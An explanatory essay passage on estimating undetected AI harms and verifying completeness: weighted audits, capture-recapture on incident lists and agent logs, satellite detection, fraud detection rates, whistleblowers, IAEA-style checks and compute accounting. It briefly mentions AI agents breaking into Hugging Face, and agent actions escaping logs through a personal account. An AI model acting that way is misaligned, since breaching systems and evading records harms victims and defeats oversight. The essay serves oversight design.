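The general rule is to divide each finding by the probability *p* that the overseer would audit that case. A harmful deployment then adds 1/*p* to the estimate if the overseer audits it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds *p* × 1/*p* = 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average over many draws), even if the risk score is poor. But the overseer must know every *p*, and none can be zero. If it audits only the 100 cases with the highest risk scores, it cannot learn anything about the other 900 by weighting its findings.

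An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true number. If the overseer audited 80 of the top 100 and only 18 of the rest, it would find about 24 harmful deployments instead of 16. But each harmful deployment found among the rest would now count as 50, so the estimate would be about 30 if the overseer found none there and about 80 if it found one.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) develops a design of this kind for the IRS, which now runs its random and targeted audits separately. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find, and the design groups returns with similar predictions. It then picks a group, giving those with higher predictions a higher chance, and draws a return from that group at random. The IRS could adjust how strongly the design favours returns with higher predictions and set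 a minimum chance for every group.

The team tested several methods by simulating audit selection on data from the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014. Each year, a method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the audit results became available to it a year later.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias in estimated misreporting | Spread of estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
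| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted risk only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted risk, plus about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed design with weighting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The mixed design found more than three times as much tax as random audits and almost as much as pure targeting. It also troubled fewer honest taxpayers than random audits did. Its estimates had hardly any bias, but they varied so much that their typical error was about 25 per cent. The method in the third row, which used a model to estimate misreporting on the returns it did not audit, had a typical error of about 10 per cent, counting both bias and spread.

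Someone who needed a single best guess would have done better with the biased method. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they are not guaranteed to be unbiased. One good reason to agree is that more audits reduce random variation but may not reduce bias, and an overseer cannot measure the bias without a random sample. The test also treated the results of the random audits as correct, so it did not account for evasion that examiners had missed.

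An AI developer could use the same design on its own logs. A classifier would score each conversation, and reviewers would read many of the high-scoring ones and a small random sample of the rest. A regulator would find this harder because it rarely has a list of deployments to sample from.

### Inspectors who know where to look

Random inspections also take up time that inspectors could spend on the worst offenders, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this drawback can be large. Working with the state's pollution regulator, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was due at least one inspection a year, with a two-in-three chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

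*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that random inspections made plants comply only slightly better. They also found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the paper's simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

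The threefold figure depends on the researchers' model of how the regulator and the plants behave, but it is still a strong argument against replacing inspectors' judgement with a lottery. It is a weaker argument against having any random inspections, because their purpose is to measure pollution at the plants that inspectors would ignore. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and random inspections can improve such information. The IRS, for example, uses its random audits to train one of the models that select returns for targeted audits.

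An overseer can combine targeted inspections with random sampling. Suppose inspectors choose 60 of 500 AI companies to examine, for any reason, and find 20 serious failures. The overseer also examines 44 of the other 440, drawn at random, and finds 2. Failures at the chosen companies count once because all of those companies were examined. Failures in the random sample count ten times because it covered one in ten of the remaining companies. The estimate for all 500 is therefore 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 serious failures. The inspectors don't have to explain their choices, as long as they make them before the random draw.

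### Comparing two incomplete lists

Without a complete list of AI harms, an overseer can't draw a sample of them, but it can use capture-recapture to estimate how many are on neither of two incomplete lists. Biologists count wild animals this way. They mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Let *N* be the true number of incidents, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the number on each list, and *m* the number on both. If the lists are independent, incidents on the second list are no more or less likely than others to be on the first. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*₂, should then be close to the share of all incidents that appear on the first, *n*₁/*N*. Setting the two equal gives

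*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In May 2024 the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC, another public collection, had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If 300 incidents were in both (an invented figure), the estimated total would be 905 × 657 / 300, or about 1,980 incidents. Together the databases would contain 1,262 different incidents, so about 720 would be missing from both.

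Now suppose that 10,000 incidents happened, journalists reported only 1,980 of them, and both databases relied entirely on the news. If each database collected its share of the reported incidents independently, 300 would still be in both and the estimate would still be 1,980. That is the correct number of reported incidents, but it excludes the 8,020 that journalists never reported. If both databases were also more likely to include the most famous stories, the overlap might rise to 500, and the estimate would fall to about 1,190.

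Other problems make the estimate too high by hiding overlap. AIAAIC accepts "controversies" as well as incidents, so some of its entries could never appear in a database of harms and near harms. Lists may also count in different units. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had. If another list recorded each victim separately, most of those records would have no match.

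A list that did not depend on journalists would be more useful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it matches them by type of risk rather than by event, so it does not give a value for *m*. It also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Insurance claims or court records might work better, though both would miss harms whose victims never learned that AI was involved.

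The method may suit companies' own records better than public databases. Using synthetic data, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. Suppose a company's AI software logs 8,000 changes that agents made to a customer database, the database's own log attributes 5,000 changes to agents, and 4,000 appear in both. The estimated total is 10,000 changes. Together the logs contain 9,000 different changes, so about 1,000 are in neither.

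Independence is more plausible here if the two logs lose records for unrelated technical reasons. With three or more lists, statisticians can also correct for some kinds of dependence. But no number of lists can reveal cases that none of them could have recorded, such as changes that an agent made through an employee's personal account.

### An independent instrument

Satellites have revealed how many fishing boats are missing from public records. The organisation Global Fishing Watch has mapped fishing since 2012 using the positions that many ships broadcast by radio. Its researchers suspected that the maps missed a lot of activity but did not know "how much and where", one of them told Mongabay (*AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing*, 2024). They therefore trained AI models to find vessels in radar and optical images from European satellites, which can show a boat even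 if it is not broadcasting.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo and colleagues, 2024) compared vessels in satellite images with broadcasts from vessels. It found that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity.

The gaps were far from random. Much of the untracked fishing was around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Public data had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, but seven in every ten fishing vessels the satellites found were in Asia, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*. Multiplying every region's count by four would have given roughly the right world total but placed much of the fishing in the wrong regions.

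The researchers also found untracked fishing vessels inside many marine protected areas. These vessels were not necessarily breaking any rule, because the law does not require every boat to broadcast. The satellite data also has gaps, since the study covered only coastal waters and the images do not show what is in a boat's nets.

The leaked HSBC records provided similar evidence about offshore bank accounts, because the clients had not chosen to disclose them. For AI, the closest equivalent may be satellite images of large data centres, which are hard to hide. A scan of the internet could find servers that offer an AI model to anyone who connects. Neither method would reveal a model on a laptop or show what people do with the models it finds.

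An overseer can also test products from the outside, as SiteAdvisor tested websites whether or not they wanted a certificate. In New York, it could send employers pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. Some pairs would go to employers that have posted an audit of their hiring tool, and others to a random sample of employers that have not. The results would show whether employers that have not posted an audit discriminate more than those that have. They could not show how much the tool contributes, because they would also reflect people's decisions in the hiring process.

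### A sudden rise in scrutiny

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, and went out of business soon after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check them thoroughly, while journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

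They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that a share *F* of companies in each group had committed fraud, and that people discovered all of it at the former Andersen clients but only a fraction *d* of it elsewhere. The rate of discovered fraud would then be *F* among the former Andersen clients and *dF* among the others. Dividing the second by the first gives *d*, the normal detection rate, even if *F* is unknown.

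| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct that led to SEC enforcement | 59 | 52% |

New auditors were most likely to uncover the first two types, so Dyck and colleagues use those for their best estimate of the share of fraud that is normally detected, which is 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 24 to 45 per cent). In an average year, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing fraud, whether or not it was detected.

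If the extra scrutiny still missed some fraud, the normal detection rate is lower than the estimated 33 per cent. But if Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than other companies, the detection rate is higher than estimated. It would be 50 per cent if there was one and a half times as much fraud among them.

The evidence is against such a large difference. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, once the extra attention had faded, misconduct came to light at similar rates in both groups. However, the suspicion around Andersen may have led people to allege fraud in borderline cases. The companies settled the alleged frauds out of court, so no court ruled on how many were real.

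A similar comparison could measure how often AI examinations detect serious faults. Suppose a firm that certifies AI products closes after a scandal, and new examiners find serious faults in 12 of its 100 former clients' products. Over the same period, ordinary checks find serious faults in 16 of 400 similar products. If the two groups started out equally faulty, ordinary checks find at most a third of the faults, and at least 48 of the 400 products are faulty.

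The reason for the extra scrutiny must be unrelated to how safe most of the products are. The attention OpenAI received after its agents broke into Hugging Face would not qualify, because the agents' behaviour prompted it.

### Whistleblowers and amnesties

Sometimes people inside a company already know what an overseer is trying to find out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators all helped detect fraud, and that detection did not depend on the obvious watchdogs (investors, auditors and the SEC). People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. The prospect of a better reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists on big cases.

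This suggests that an AI regulator should protect and pay employees who report hidden problems, especially those who work with internal models. But the study included only frauds that somebody had exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent. Employees can also report only what they notice and understand, so a reward will not reveal a model's fault that everyone in the company has missed.

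Tips are better for finding cases than for estimating how common they are. If a regulator doubles the reward and receives twice as many tips, the companies may be no more dangerous than before.

An amnesty reduces the penalties for wrongdoers who come forward. The American programmes for offshore accounts, for instance, gave researchers a way to check earlier audits. An AI regulator could similarly promise lenient treatment to companies that report past incidents before a deadline.

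Suppose companies the regulator has already inspected list 40 incidents that occurred before the inspections, including all 10 that the inspectors found. The inspectors then detected at most 25 per cent of the incidents, and less if the companies are still hiding others. The companies must list the incidents that the inspectors found, or the detection rate will appear to be zero.

Companies with the most to lose may stay silent despite an amnesty, particularly if victims can still sue them. Repeated amnesties could also discourage prompt reporting, because a company that expects another one can wait for it.

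### Checking a list and checking that it is complete

Overseers would need these indirect methods less if companies had to declare every AI system and someone verified that the declarations were complete. Checking only the declared systems would not verify this. Nuclear inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared sites before they discovered in 1991 that it also had an undeclared weapons program.

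The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Laura Rockwood, who worked on the legal side of these inspections for 28 years, describes their history in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. For the first 20 years of its comprehensive agreements with states, the agency mainly checked declared material at declared facilities. It evaluated each facility separately and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

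After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA had missed. Part of it was close to research sites that the agency was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Australia's delegate told the agency's Board of Governors that Iraq had even produced and separated undeclared plutonium inside inspected facilities.

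The IAEA now distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if the material on it is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq's declaration could have been entirely correct and still have omitted a weapons programme.

The board confirmed between 1991 and 1993 that inspectors had a duty to check completeness, but inspectors had few tools for doing so. In 1997 the board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors routine access to more information and more locations. The IAEA also began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

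It remains much harder to establish that a state has declared all of its nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, but for another 92 states it could conclude this only about declared material. The number of states in the first group was still 75 a year later, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

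If the IAEA searches a country thoroughly for signs of undeclared nuclear activities and finds none, that is evidence that there are none. Some states have objected that nobody can prove a negative, and the IAEA accepts that it can never be certain. Before the Iraq war of 2003, inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and it had not.

Proof of completeness can also make inspections less burdensome. If the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, it may inspect a power reactor there once a year instead of four times.

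### What completeness would require for AI

An overseer would first need inventories from the organisations that build and use AI systems. It would then have to compare them with records that those organisations' AI teams did not write, such as invoices, staff interviews and network traffic. If a hospital declares four AI tools but pays seven AI suppliers, the overseer can ask about the suppliers whose products are missing from the inventory. The Netherlands Court of Audit did a simple version of this when it asked government bodies which systems they used and compared the answers with the public register.

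For large models, an overseer could compare the training runs a developer declares with the developer's computing power. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If declared training, research and customer use account for 2.8 × 10^26, about 3 × 10^25 operations remain unexplained.

That gap is only a tenth of the total, and idle chips or failed experiments might explain it. But it is also three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To rule out a single undeclared model at that threshold, the records would have to be accurate to within about 3 per cent of the total. Even then, they would not reveal someone retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards.

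The overseer would also need a legal right to investigate discrepancies by visiting undeclared data centres, questioning staff and reading logs. METR's evaluators at Anthropic do not have this right.

All of these methods can expose confidential information. Logs contain patients' symptoms and lawyers' advice to clients. Records of computing power could reveal to a rival when a company is about to finish a new model, and a public inventory could show criminals which fraud detection system a bank uses. Anthropic cited this kind of concern when it redacted METR's report.

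An overseer can reduce these drawbacks by collecting less information. A cloud company could report how much computing power each large customer used without disclosing what the customer did with it. Inspectors could read sensitive logs on the company's premises and take away only their findings. An overseer could also read a random sample of conversations and leave the rest private. A few hundred may be enough to estimate how common a fairly frequent problem is. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a sample that small would almost certainly contain no examples, so the overseer would have to read far more or rely on other evidence.

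Nuclear material is also scarce, heavy and difficult to make, whereas anyone can copy a model onto a hard drive in minutes. Overseers may be able to list nearly all of the largest data centres and training runs, but they cannot list every copy of an open-weight model and will still have to estimate how many exist.
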